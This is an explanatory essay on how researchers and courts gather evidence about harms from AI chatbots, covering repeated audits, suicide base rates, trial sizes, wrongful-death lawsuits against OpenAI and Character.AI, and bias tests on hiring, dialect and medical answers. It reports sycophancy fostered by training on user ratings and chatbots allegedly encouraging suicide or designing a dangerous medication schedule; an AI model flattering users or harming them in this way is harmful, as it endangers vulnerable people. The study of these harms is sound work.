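In June 2026 a journal published a comparison of medical AI products that researchers had tested in autumn 2025 and February 2026. The oncologist Vinay Prasad called the paper "already obsolete" and said academic medicine was too slow to study such products. He is right if the question is which product is most accurate today. But an old study can still be informative if its finding concerns people or institutions. Steven Schwartz's colleague signed a court document without reading the cases in it, and a better version of ChatGPT would not have changed that. People's preference for flattering replies probably doesn't depend much on the version either.

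A model's next update may block a particular prompt that defeats its safeguards, or correct a particular wrong dose it gives. Findings about how companies train their models can stay relevant for as long as companies use the same methods. If training on users' ratings encourages sycophancy, the problem can return in any model whose developer relies on such ratings, as it did in GPT-4o.

A newer model may still have an old flaw. OpenAI acknowledged in July 2023 that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse", as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing*, the latest group of models had the highest average score, but models from the same period differed so much that a recent release date was not a reliable sign of quality. Checking whether a flaw is gone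 therefore requires running the old test again. Retiring a model also doesn't undo any injury it caused or settle who should pay for it.

Reviews that combine studies have a further problem, because one name can cover several models. A 2026 review of LLMs in mental health care pooled four studies under the label "GPT-4". Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, objected that these may have tested different versions, so the combined figure "corresponds to no single system a clinician could deploy". The reviewers replied that treatments in health research are rarely identical across studies, and that their estimate is an average over closely related models (Johnson, Leung and Chan, 2026, *Authors’ Reply*). That is a reasonable defence of the average as a summary of past results, but the average is less useful to a clinic choosing a product, because the clinic cannot offer a model that has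 been retired, whereas it can still offer a talking therapy that was studied a decade ago.

### Shortening the delay

Access to archived models would do the most to make studies repeatable. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again, but gives no date. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep running a model after its shutdown, but few universities could afford this. A company could instead run old models for researchers for a few weeks each year. An archived model would still lack the app's system prompt, filters and memory unless the company kept those too.

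Researchers can preserve models' replies, which remain useful after the versions that produced them are no longer available. Chen and colleagues released all their prompts and the models' answers, so Narayanan and Kapoor could see that GPT-4 had listed possible factors without checking them.

A repeated audit puts the same questions to each new version of a model. *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) used this approach to track safety messages in medical answers. Detecting small changes requires large samples. If the true rate of dangerous replies rises from 3% to 4%, two rounds of 1,000 independent replies would typically differ by only 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 10,000 replies in each round, the difference would typically be 3.8 standard errors. Auditors should also keep some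 questions secret, in case a developer trains its next model on the published ones.

A standing panel of users would help researchers study sudden changes to models. They would recruit people, get ethics approval and register their questions in advance, then survey the same people every week. With such a panel, researchers could have compared people's moods and decisions before, during and after the GPT-4o update. No other design would have had a baseline in place on April 24. However, a panel would be expensive, some members would drop out, and even several thousand people would include few cases of a rare injury.

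Preprints appear sooner than journal articles but are somewhat less reliable. Gabashvili found that models in preprints were about 109 days younger than those in manuscripts submitted to journals, after adjusting for the year and how the papers were found, though the difference was not significant after further adjustments. For example, the first version of the paper on GPT-4's handling of prime numbers spread a misleading impression within days, but public criticism also came quickly, and a corrected version followed in October 2023.

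Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that trials treat the model as a replaceable part. A trial could give one group the current version of a chatbot, give the other group no chatbot, and update the model during the trial. The result would describe the effect of a policy, such as offering patients a chatbot, and might remain useful after one or two new releases. It would be less useful for identifying which version caused any harm.

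### Acting before the evidence is complete

Even with these remedies, evidence takes time to gather, so governments have to decide how much of it to wait for. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on weak evidence may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but if they wait, a harm may become widespread or impossible to prevent. The report describes a partial solution in which governments or companies agree in advance which warning signs would trigger particular measures.

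In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that a high standard of proof skews regulation, because companies hold much of the evidence and have reason to release the favourable part, and because some harms are much easier to measure than others. If regulators act only on proof, a company can delay them by disclosing little. They compare this with the tobacco industry, which called for more research to delay regulation. They recommend starting with rules that produce evidence, such as requiring companies to register models, report incidents and give outside assessors access.

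Others want stronger proof before governments restrict the technology itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures based on speculative risks could do serious damage, for example by concentrating AI in a few companies. They prefer policies that would make sense under many possible futures, and they too want governments to invest in reducing the uncertainty. The two camps differ mainly over limits on building or releasing models, where restricting too much or too little could do serious harm.

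The standard of proof should depend on how burdensome a rule is and how easily a government can reverse it. A government does not need proof that a chatbot has injured anyone before it requires the company to publish the error rate of its suicide classifier, but it would need a great deal of proof before banning adults from using companion chatbots. Waiting for proof is also a policy choice, and it means the public uses each new model before independent evidence about it exists.

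In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. He did so partly because he thought it lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He then requested an expert report, which recommended incident reporting, and a year after the veto he signed SB 53, which imposed much narrower reporting duties.

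## Showing that a model caused an injury

Even with complete incident reports, a government would know only that people came to harm after using a chatbot. To find out whether the chatbot was the cause, one has to compare what happened with the counterfactual. If Y₁ is someone's outcome with the chatbot and Y₀ the outcome without it, the effect on that person is

Y₁ − Y₀

but nobody can observe both. Researchers therefore compare groups of people, and the result is only as good as the match between the groups. The comparison can mislead because the injury is common anyway, because people in distress seek out chatbots, because only some cases become public, or because the chatbot replaced something better or worse.

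### How many deaths to expect anyway

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. The worldwide suicide rate in 2021 was 8.9 per 100,000 people, according to World Health Organization figures reported by UN News (2025). Rounding the rate to 9, and supposing that ChatGPT has no effect on suicide and that its users resemble the world's population, the expected number of suicides among them in a year is

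800,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 72,000

That is almost 1,400 deaths a week among people who had recently used ChatGPT, and some of them would have told it about their plans.

If ChatGPT raised the suicide rate by 1%, another 720 people would die each year, but the increase would be almost impossible to detect in the statistics. IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) reports that the worldwide rate fell from 9.0 to 8.9 per 100,000 people between 2019 and 2021, which is also a change of about 1%, before ChatGPT existed.

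The expected number is uncertain because ChatGPT's users are not a random sample of the world's population. The rate was 4.0 per 100,000 in the Eastern Mediterranean region and 11.5 in Africa, so the same calculation gives 32,000 deaths with the first rate and 92,000 with the second. The rate also varies by age and sex. Nobody knows the baseline to within several thousand deaths, let alone to within 720.

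A few dozen known deaths are therefore compatible with ChatGPT slightly increasing the suicide rate, having no effect on it, or even lowering it, if it dissuades more people from suicide than it encourages. But even if ChatGPT lowered the overall rate, it could still have contributed to a particular death.

### Who uses chatbots, and which cases become known

People may talk to a chatbot for hours because they already feel lonely or depressed. Researchers call this reverse causation, since the supposed injury leads to the use. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are in distress, and half of them use a chatbot heavily, as do a tenth of the other 900. Of the 140 heavy users, 50 (36%) would be in distress, compared with 50 (6%) of the remaining 860 people. Heavy users would be about six times as likely to be in distress even if the chatbot had no effect on them. Researchers can correct for this if they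 measured distress before the heavy use began, but they seldom have.

Reported cases are also a selected sample. Journalists and lawyers look for people who died and whose conversations were alarming, so every published case has both features. For example, 50 people might die out of 100,000 who had an alarming conversation. If 50 of another 100,000 equally distressed people died without such a conversation, the conversations made no difference. If only 25 of them died, the conversations may have doubled the risk. News reports would look the same in both cases because they cover only the deaths in the first group. Selection can also hide injuries, since some families never unlock the dead person's phone. It hides benefits too, because someone whom a chatbot talked out of suicide has no reason to sue.

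A chatbot's effect also depends on what it replaces. Suppose that 30% of depressed people recover without help, 40% with a chatbot and 60% with a therapist. If 20 of 100 depressed chatbot users would otherwise have seen a therapist and the other 80 would have had no help, 36 would have recovered without the chatbot and 40 recover with it. If 50 would have seen a therapist, 45 would have recovered without the chatbot, so the same replies to the same people result in five fewer recoveries. A chatbot may also replace a friend, a crisis line or a web forum that encourages self-harm.

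### How large a trial would have to be

A randomized trial deals with most of these problems, because chance decides who uses the chatbot, so the groups differ only by luck in how distressed they were beforehand. But luck matters a great deal when the injury is rare. If a share p₁ of people suffer an injury without the chatbot and p₂ with it, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

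The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (80% power). To detect a rise from 1 to 2 injuries per 1,000 people, a trial needs about 23,500 people in each group. Its outcome would depend on roughly 24 injuries in one group and 47 in the other.

The table applies the formula to suicide over one year. The figure for attempts is based on an assumed 20 attempts for each death. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* cites indications that there may be more than 20 attempts for each adult who dies by suicide.

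| Outcome | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide attempt | 180 per 100,000 | 360 per 100,000 | 13,000 |
| Suicide, if the risk doubles | 9 per 100,000 | 18 per 100,000 | 262,000 |
| Suicide, if the risk rises by 1% | 9 per 100,000 | 9.09 per 100,000 | 1.75 billion |

Real trials need more people than this because participants don't always stick to their assigned group. If a fifth of the chatbot group stop using it and a fifth of the other group start, the measured difference shrinks to 60% of its true size. The trial with 23,500 people per group would then need about 65,000 per group.

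Ethics rules are another obstacle. No review board would let researchers assign people to a chatbot expected to encourage suicide, and it would normally require researchers to step in if a participant were in danger, which would prevent some of the injuries they wanted to count. Many trials also exclude the people at greatest risk. Researchers can, however, give half the participants a safer version of a chatbot, or ask half of a group of heavy users to cut down. They can also measure milder and more common outcomes such as loneliness and mood, though finding that a chatbot worsens mood would not establish whether it also causes deaths.

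### What incident databases count

Without trials of rare injuries, the public record consists largely of reports of individual events. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors group news reports about the same event into a single entry. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor automatically collects events from news reports.

Like Charlotin's database of court cases, neither collection has a denominator (a total number of users or conversations), so neither can be used to calculate a rate. Even the numerator is unclear, because entries vary so much in size. The OECD entry *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* covers a study of 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients but counts as one incident, as one person's death would. The 54,000 figure is the number of patients studied, not the number harmed. According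 to the AI-generated explanation on the page, chatbot use has "directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides", but this explanation relies partly on legal actions in which the parties dispute causation.

These databases are better at revealing new kinds of harm. Drug regulators use voluntary reports of side effects this way. To compensate partly for the missing denominator, they check whether a side effect makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about others. If self-harm accounted for 30% of the reports about one chatbot and 5% of those about its rivals, that would be a good reason to investigate, but not proof, because a single famous lawsuit can prompt many similar reports.

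### What lawsuits add

A wrongful-death suit can produce far more detail about a single injury than any database. Before the trial, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. In a motion that accompanies San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), lawyers in the first California cases against OpenAI said they expected terabytes of data and testimony from many company employees and experts. Experts for both sides can read the whole chat history, not just the passages that one side chose to make public.

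A complete chat history can also help test for reverse causation, because every message has a date. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), his family alleges that his conversations with ChatGPT changed after he mentioned a book about the Roman emperor and philosopher Marcus Aurelius, and that he began to express suicidal thoughts in late March. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, his father says that the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek idea of a good life) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. If the full record confirms this order of events, it would count against the explanation that he turned to ChatGPT because he was already suicidal, although a teenager can be in distress for months without telling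 a chatbot.

The first prominent case ended without any finding on causation. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024, blaming the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, on his intimate conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. Character.AI argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech covered the chatbots' words, a defence that doesn't depend on what caused the death. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida let the claims of defective design and missing warnings go ahead in May 2025, but the parties settled before the court ruled on the merits, according to Mondaq. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. A bankruptcy filing normally puts any remaining lawsuits against a company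 on hold.

OpenAI disputes causation in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Adam Raine's parents filed in August 2025. The parents allege that over several months ChatGPT went from helping with their son's homework to being his "suicide coach", a phrase quoted by Courthouse News. OpenAI answered that the boy's misuse of the platform caused his actions, according to Kang (2025), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*. It also argued that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if all of this is true, ChatGPT could still have contributed to his death, because a person at high risk may be easier to influence.

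OpenAI's defence is different when a user has attacked other people. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman at Florida State University was planning and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The law's test of causation differs from a statistician's. In California, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant's conduct or product was more likely than not a "substantial factor" in the death. It need not be the only cause, but it generally doesn't count if the death would have happened anyway. If using a chatbot multiplies the risk of death by R, the chance that it caused any one death among its users is roughly

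(R − 1) / R

If an exposure doubles a risk, the chance that it caused a given case is 50%, and some American courts have required evidence of at least a doubling in cases about drugs and chemicals. If it raises the risk by 1%, the chance is about 1%. None of those 720 families could therefore win their case with statistics alone, even though the 720 deaths were real. A chat history can change this by showing that the chatbot affected one user far more than the average user. Because a verdict in the Raines' case would concern one user, it would not show whether ChatGPT had raised the suicide rate, whichever side won.

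Evidence of causation is stronger when the alleged mechanism is physical. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a 2026 suit by the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. Doctors can compare that schedule with accepted practice, and they know that stopping such drugs can cause seizures. The court would still need to know whether she followed the schedule and how likely she was to die anyway, since some people with epilepsy die while taking their full dose.

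By December 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman of the San Francisco Superior Court was overseeing 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI, up from 12 in February. Five of the first eight were over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers wrote that those eight cases involved the same version of ChatGPT, which would make them easier to compare with one another than most published studies are. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI contends, a service. If it is a product, the families would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless, but they would still have to prove that a defect caused the injury. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that the negligence and wrongful-death claims will probably depend on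 causation and the facts of each case.

Some suits may reveal a lot about OpenAI without showing whether its models caused an injury. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued the company, mainly for claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A state can often win a case about deceptive claims without proving that the product caused any particular death. Any of the cases could also end in a settlement that keeps the evidence sealed.

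### Between a single case and a trial

Sometimes an outside event decides who can use a chatbot, for reasons that have nothing to do with the users' health. Researchers call this a natural experiment. In the spring of 2023, for example, OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks after an order from the country's data protection authority. A researcher could compare the change in some outcome in Italy with the change in a similar country that kept ChatGPT:

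effect of the ban = (Italy during − Italy before) − (other country during − other country before)

If weekly hospital admissions for self-harm fell from 100 to 94 in Italy and from 100 to 98 in the other country, the estimated effect of the ban would be four fewer admissions a week. The method assumes that without the ban both countries would have followed the same trend. It can also detect an effect only if the effect is large or the outcome is common. In a country with 4,000 suicides a year, about 300 would occur during a four-week ban, and chance alone could move that number by about 11% in either direction. People who reached the chatbot through a foreign connection would make any effect look smaller.

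Outages are more frequent than bans, but they last hours, so they can reveal only immediate effects, and many users switch to another chatbot. An outage can also make a chatbot look misleadingly beneficial if people who depend on it become distressed when it stops working, much as smokers feel worse when their cigarettes are taken away.

Age limits make another comparison possible. Character.AI stopped allowing under-18s to hold open-ended conversations in November 2025. Teenagers just below and just above 18 are otherwise much alike, so if the chats had been doing harm, 17-year-olds should have started doing better relative to 18-year-olds after that date. Teenagers who lied about their age would weaken the comparison.

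Staggered rollouts, in which a company gives a new feature to some accounts before others, could provide the most informative evidence. If chance determines the order, the rollout amounts to a randomized trial with millions of participants, which is large enough to study outcomes that no university could. But only the company knows which accounts had the feature on which day, while hospitals and public registries hold the injury records. Someone would have to link the two sets of records, with the users' permission or under a law that allowed it.

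Researchers can also compare people with themselves. Suppose they obtain the chat histories of 200 people who went to hospital after a suicide attempt, and compare the week before the attempt with a week two months earlier. If 60 people used the chatbot heavily only in the later week and 20 only in the earlier one, the odds of an attempt were about three times as high in weeks of heavy use. The other 120 people, whose use was similar in both weeks, don't affect the result. Sex, upbringing and long-standing illness can't explain the difference, since they were the same in both weeks. A crisis that began between the two weeks could explain it, by leading to both the attempt and the heavy use. Researchers can check for this by looking at the same people's web searches and phone calls. If these rose just as sharply, the crisis is the likelier explanation.

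Researchers can also look for a dose-response relationship, in which injury increases with exposure. This is fairly good evidence that a poison caused an illness, because sick people don't usually take more of the poison. It is weaker evidence for chatbots, because people who feel worse may well talk to them for longer. The trial that OpenAI ran with MIT was randomized, but participants decided how much to use the chatbot, so the link it found between heavy use and loneliness could run in either direction. A better measure of the dose would be how often the chatbot endorsed a delusion or a suicidal plan, compared among people who had been equally distressed at the start and had used it for the same number of hours.

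## Unequal treatment by race, dialect, religion and gender

A researcher can test a model for discrimination by sending it the same job application twice and changing only the name. If the answers differ consistently, the name is the cause. Studies of how chatbots affect their users can't make such a direct comparison, because nobody can live the same year both with and without a chatbot. The matched-pair test also needs only black-box access, which helps explain why some of the earliest independent findings about LLMs concern discrimination.

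### How the test works

Economists first used the test on human employers. In a study published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, as Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. Applicants with distinctively White names received about 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. In 2022 Kline, Rose and Walters reported a gap of 1.6 percentage points from about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies.

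Gao and colleagues applied the same design to 14 LLMs. In one request, a model might receive a real job posting and the profile of an applicant called Emily, with her degree, grades and past jobs. In another, it receives the same posting and the same profile, but the applicant is called Lakisha. The prompt tells the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. If b is the number of pairs in which only the White-sounding name gets a "yes", c the number in which only the Black-sounding name does, and n the total number of pairs, the gap is

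(b − c) / n

For GPT-3.5, b was 953, c was 443 and n was 24,024, so the gap was 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names.

Large samples are necessary because both applicants in a pair usually get the same answer. GPT-3.5 gave them different answers in only 5.8% of pairs. At that rate, a test with 80% power needs about 1,100 pairs to detect a gap of two percentage points, and about 18,000 to detect a gap of half a percentage point.

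*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) included résumés without names, because comparing two names can't show whether a model favours one or marks down the other. One Gemini model rated a weak résumé lower with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with no name. Comparing only the named résumés could have missed this.

### Religion

*Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (Abid, Farooqi and Zou, 2021) reports one of the first such tests of an LLM. The researchers gave GPT-3 the words "Two Muslims walked into a" and had it continue the text 100 times. They classed 66 of the continuations as violent, compared with about 15% when the sentence was about Christians. When they asked GPT-3 to complete an analogy, it matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" 23% of the time.

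Abid and colleagues counted a text as violent if it contained any keyword from a list. One keyword was "shot", so a story about two shots of vodka would count. Such errors would affect texts about every religion and can't explain a gap of about 50 points. However, the keywords also don't distinguish Muslims who commit violence from Muslims who suffer it.

OpenAI has since retired that model, and the results for its successors varied. *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2023) found few violent continuations and only a weak bias in InstructGPT, a version trained to avoid offensive text. Violent continuations became several times more common when the prompt used typical Muslim names instead of the word "Muslims". The bias was many times stronger in ChatGPT than in InstructGPT with either kind of prompt. All these experiments concern only the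 models' output, since only the researchers asked for the stories.

### Dialect

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 models without naming any group, because developers can train a model to speak well of any group that a prompt names. They gave the models tweets in African American English and in standard American English, and asked about the people who wrote them. In some experiments the two texts had the same meaning, as with "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up".

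The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs than other speakers. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of the speakers of African American English and 62.1% of the others. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the speakers of African American English and 22.8% of the others.

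The models' overt statements about race were much more favourable. A preprint of the study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, reports that when the prompt named African Americans, GPT-4 associated them most strongly with the adjectives "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". It associated speakers of African American English most strongly with "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human ratings. This training made the overt stereotypes more favourable but did not significantly change the covert ones. A developer that tests only prompts naming a group could therefore wrongly conclude that it has solved the problem.

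The team also tested Appalachian English and texts with random errors to see whether the models were biased against non-standard English in general, and concluded that such a bias could not adequately explain the results. But ten of the 12 models were versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, which are much weaker than modern chatbots. The team also acknowledges that the tasks, such as sentencing a defendant on the basis of a tweet, were artificial.

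Newer models still show some of this bias. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. When the models rated each tweet separately, they favoured standard English, mostly by small to moderate amounts. The gaps generally grew when the models rated both versions together, as they might when ranking job applicants; for DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was about 50% larger. Naming the dialects in these comparisons widened the gaps further for two of the models, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found more favourable views when a prompt named African Americans.

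Some of the largest gaps were in how articulate or unsophisticated the tweets seemed. Human readers might also rate a casual tweet as less sophisticated than its translation into standard English. Without their ratings, it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from prejudice against the dialect.

### Résumés

In a test published in 2024, Bloomberg reporters asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rank eight nearly identical résumés for each of four jobs. The résumés had names typical of Black, White, Hispanic and Asian men and women. The reporters repeated the ranking up to 1,000 times per job, shuffling the order. An unbiased model would put each group first about 12.5% of the time. For a software engineering job, Black women's names came first 11% of the time, 36% less often than those of the most successful group, according to passages quoted in Lerner's *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*. Bloomberg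 concluded that GPT-3.5's rankings would fail benchmarks for job discrimination, FlowingData (2024) reported.

The best-known American benchmark is the four-fifths rule, which flags possible discrimination if an employer selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. It is a poor guide when there are eight groups and only 1,000 rankings, because an unbiased model would fail it more than half the time. Chance alone would typically put the top group first about 141 times and the bottom group first about 109 times, or 77% as often.

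Lerner, writing for a company that offers practice interviews, checked whether chance could explain Bloomberg's published data. She found that GPT-3.5's preferences were statistically significant for financial analysts and human resources specialists, but not for software engineers or retail managers. GPT-4's were not significant for any of the four jobs. Her headline, "ChatGPT isn't racist", overstates her results, and she concedes that a larger sample might reveal bias in GPT-4. Her finding on software engineers is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's figures. If 11% was 36% below the top group's share, the top group came first about 17% of the time, which would almost never happen by chance in 1,000 rankings.

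Newer models give different results. The table shows six of the 14 models that Gao and colleagues tested. Positive numbers mean the model favoured White or male applicants, and negative numbers mean it favoured Black or female applicants.

| Model | White minus Black (percentage points) | Men minus women (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | −5.80 |
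| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 (weak evidence) | No clear gap |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 (weak evidence) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, though two of those results could be due to chance given how many models the team tested. The largest gap was 3.0 points, for a small version of Llama 3.1. This is nearly twice the gap Kline and his co-authors found among human employers, who favoured White names, and it would be just as unfair to the applicants who lost out.

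Gao and colleagues think that developers' later training first reversed the bias and then reduced it. This is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5, and they used a single prompt. Most of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models they tested were small, cheap versions, though a company screening thousands of applications might well choose one of those. The results don't contradict the research on dialect, because a model can treat names fairly and still mark applicants down for how they write.

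Another study of GPT-3.5 Turbo shows how much study design matters. According to VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, the model scored applicants, and the study assumed that those with at least 80 points out of 100 would advance. The model's bias raised Black women's chances of advancing by 1.7 percentage points and white women's by 1.4, and lowered Black men's by 1.4. Gao and colleagues found that a model of the same name favoured men, but they used different prompts and résumés, and possibly a different version of the model.

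VoxDev's figures also show why researchers need to look at race and gender together. HR Dive reported that three LLMs in a University of Washington study favoured names typical of Black women in 67% of cases but names typical of Black men in only 15%. An average for all Black applicants would have hidden the disadvantage to Black men.

### Medical answers and care records

An applicant's name should not affect how a job application is judged, but a patient's sex or ancestry can be medically relevant. Researchers who test for bias in medical answers therefore have to use cases in which the right answer is the same for everyone, or check whether a model repeats claims about race that science has refuted.

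Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, took the second approach. They asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, Bard and Claude nine questions, five times each, and every chatbot repeated at least one discredited idea about race. One GPT-4 answer, for example, gave normal lung function as 10–15% lower in Black people. When the question about lung capacity didn't mention race, no chatbot gave a race-based answer. All four correctly denied that white people have larger brains. Five repetitions per question are too few to estimate how often the errors occur.

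Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, used 19 medical training cases for which the list of likely diagnoses should not depend on race or gender. They changed only those details and gave each version to GPT-4 25 times. GPT-4 was more likely to suggest diagnoses that fitted stereotypes, and its recommendations for expensive procedures varied with the patient's demographic group. When the researchers asked it to invent 1,000 patients for each of 18 conditions, it exaggerated real differences in who gets each condition.

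A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, however, found that GPT-4 diagnosed and triaged patients about as well as doctors without introducing racial or ethnic bias, according to HealthITAnalytics' *Large Language Model Diagnoses, Triages Without Introducing Biases*. Such results are in the minority. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* covered 16 studies of gender bias, and 15 of them found it, though journals may be less likely to publish null results.

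In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took social workers' records on 617 older people in London, made a male and a female version of each, and had several models summarise both. Llama 3 showed no significant differences. Google's Gemma used words about physical health about 5% more often for men and tended to describe women's needs more vaguely. In one pair of summaries, the man had "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", while the woman was "independent and able to maintain her personal care" despite her limitations. The differences arose mostly because Gemma left out women's problems, rather than because it invented problems for men.

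A care manager who read only the second summary might reasonably offer less help. But Rickman did not show the summaries to care managers, so the study shows that a model can produce biased summaries from realistic records, not that any woman received less care. He also used only short records, and both models date from 2024.

### The objections

Most of these prompts are artificial. Real applicants differ in far more than their names, and an employer's software may hide names from the model. But the artificial design isolates the cause of a difference in the model's answers, since applicants who differ in several ways may get different answers for good reasons. Researchers can make the tests more realistic and still isolate the cause, as Rickman did with care records and Gao and colleagues did with 6,007 real job postings.

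The results also depend on wording. Bard gave race-based advice on kidney function when asked how to "estimate" it, but did not respond when asked how to "calculate" it. For this reason, Zack and colleagues used several prompts for each experiment. A gap that appears with ten prompts is much better evidence than one found with a single prompt, though neither shows how often the gap occurs in practice.

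A human usually makes the final decision, but may find it hard to correct a biased recommendation when seeing one case at a time. Emily Alsentzer, one of Zack's co-authors, told Medical Xpress (2023) that clinicians struggle to detect systematic bias when they look at individual patients. A care manager who reads a summary of Mrs Smith's needs does not see the summary that a Mr Smith would have received. A recruiter who reads only the model's shortlist never sees the people it left out.

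The most important missing comparison is usually with human decision-makers. If a model with a gap of one point replaces recruiters with a gap of two, discrimination falls, even though an audit would correctly find the model biased. Gao and colleagues used a design from field studies, which allows a rough comparison, but the employers in field studies were making real decisions about whom to call back, while the models were answering a prompt. Prejudices also vary from one human employer to another, whereas many employers may use the same model, so an applicant it scores poorly could be rejected by all of them.

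### Real hiring decisions

The best evidence from real decisions concerns an older kind of AI. Pymetrics, a hiring technology company, had applicants play games meant to measure traits such as focus and generosity, then used algorithms to recommend some applicants to employers. A team led by Rishi Bommasani analysed more than 4 million applications from 2018 to 2022, according to Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026).

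Across all jobs, the recommendations passed the four-fifths rule, but pooling can hide discrimination. Suppose one job's algorithm recommends 60% of white and 40% of Black applicants, another's does the reverse, and each group applies to the two jobs in equal numbers. Both algorithms fail the rule, but the combined rates are equal. When the researchers examined 1,746 positions separately, 10.6% failed the rule for Black applicants, and about 26% of applications from Black candidates went to those positions, as Fortune (2026) reported. If the algorithms had recommended all racial groups at the same rate, they would have recommended 40,000 more applications from Black and Asian candidates. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than one would expect if companies had decided independently.

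This study comes closer to measuring actual injury than any of the tests on LLMs, because the algorithms judged real applicants. It also measures how often the problem occurs with one company's product. It doesn't show how many people missed out on a job, since employers could ignore a recommendation and some applicants would have failed at a later stage. The study also doesn't show how LLMs would treat the same applicants. Bommasani says there is hardly any other way to get such data, because companies keep it private.

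Lawsuits may produce more evidence. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software is widely used by large American companies, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. The ruling doesn't decide whether the claims are true. To prove them, the plaintiffs' experts would need records of who applied, how the software rated each applicant and whom the employers hired. They would also need to establish which decisions, if any, involved an LLM.

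## False answers in law, news, elections and medicine

Researchers can show that a model's reply is false only if someone knows what is true. A test for discrimination can work without a known right answer because it compares the model's replies with one another. Researchers usually call a model's false statements hallucinations, but they disagree about what counts as one. On legal questions alone, published hallucination rates range from 17% to 88%.

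### How researchers measure an error rate

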